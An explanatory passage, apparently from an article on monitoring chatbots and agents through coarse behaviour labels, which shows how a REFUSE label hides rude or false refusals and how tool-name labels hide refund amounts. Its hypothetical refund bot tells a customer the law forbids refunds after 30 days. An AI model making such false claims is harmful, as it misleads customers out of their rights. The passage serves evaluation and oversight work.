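Suppose the refund chatbot refuses three customers whose orders are 40 days old:

- "I'm sorry, but we can only refund orders within 30 days."
- "You had 30 days. That's your problem, not ours."
- "I'm afraid the law doesn't allow refunds after 30 days."

All three get the label REFUSE. The second is rude, and the third is false and could stop the customer from asserting a legal right. If $\ell$ is the label of a reply $y$, then

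$$P(y\mid h)=P(\ell\mid h)\,P(y\mid \ell,h),$$

and the machine describes only the first factor. It can predict every refusal perfectly while the share of false ones rises from zero to all of them.

Tool calls have the same problem. Labels that hold only the tool's name, as in several of Cho and colleagues' collections, leave out the values the agent passed, so a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund would look identical. A register for the amount would fix this case.

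A label can also be wrong about the property it names. The software in *Old Habits Die Hard* recognised refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so it missed a reply that called a request for a pyramid-scheme email "disallowed content". It also marked "france, russia, and great britain" as a factual error because the reference answer listed the same countries in a different order. In a check of 900 answers, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

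No amount of work on the machine can recover what the labels lost. Cho and colleagues tried grouping their labels according to how runs ended, which improved failure prediction by 0.044 AUROC on average. On ATBench, a collection of agent runs marked safe or unsafe, the gain was 0.143. But they also prove that for any such grouping,

$$H(Y\mid C)\ge H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the outcome $Y$ once you know the group $C$ or the original label $A$. A group can never reveal more than the labels it contains.

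The shop therefore has to return to the text and split REFUSE into finer labels, such as "refuses with the correct reason" and "refuses with a false reason". Someone, or another model, then has to check each reason against the shop's rules, and will make some mistakes. Each distinction also doubles the number of refusal labels, so dividing refusals by truth, politeness and whether the chatbot offers an alternative turns one state into eight, most of them rare.

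For most states, it is more practical to keep the broad label and attach a random sample of the replies it covers. If 3% of refusals contain a false legal claim, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen refusals has a 95% chance of finding at least one such claim.
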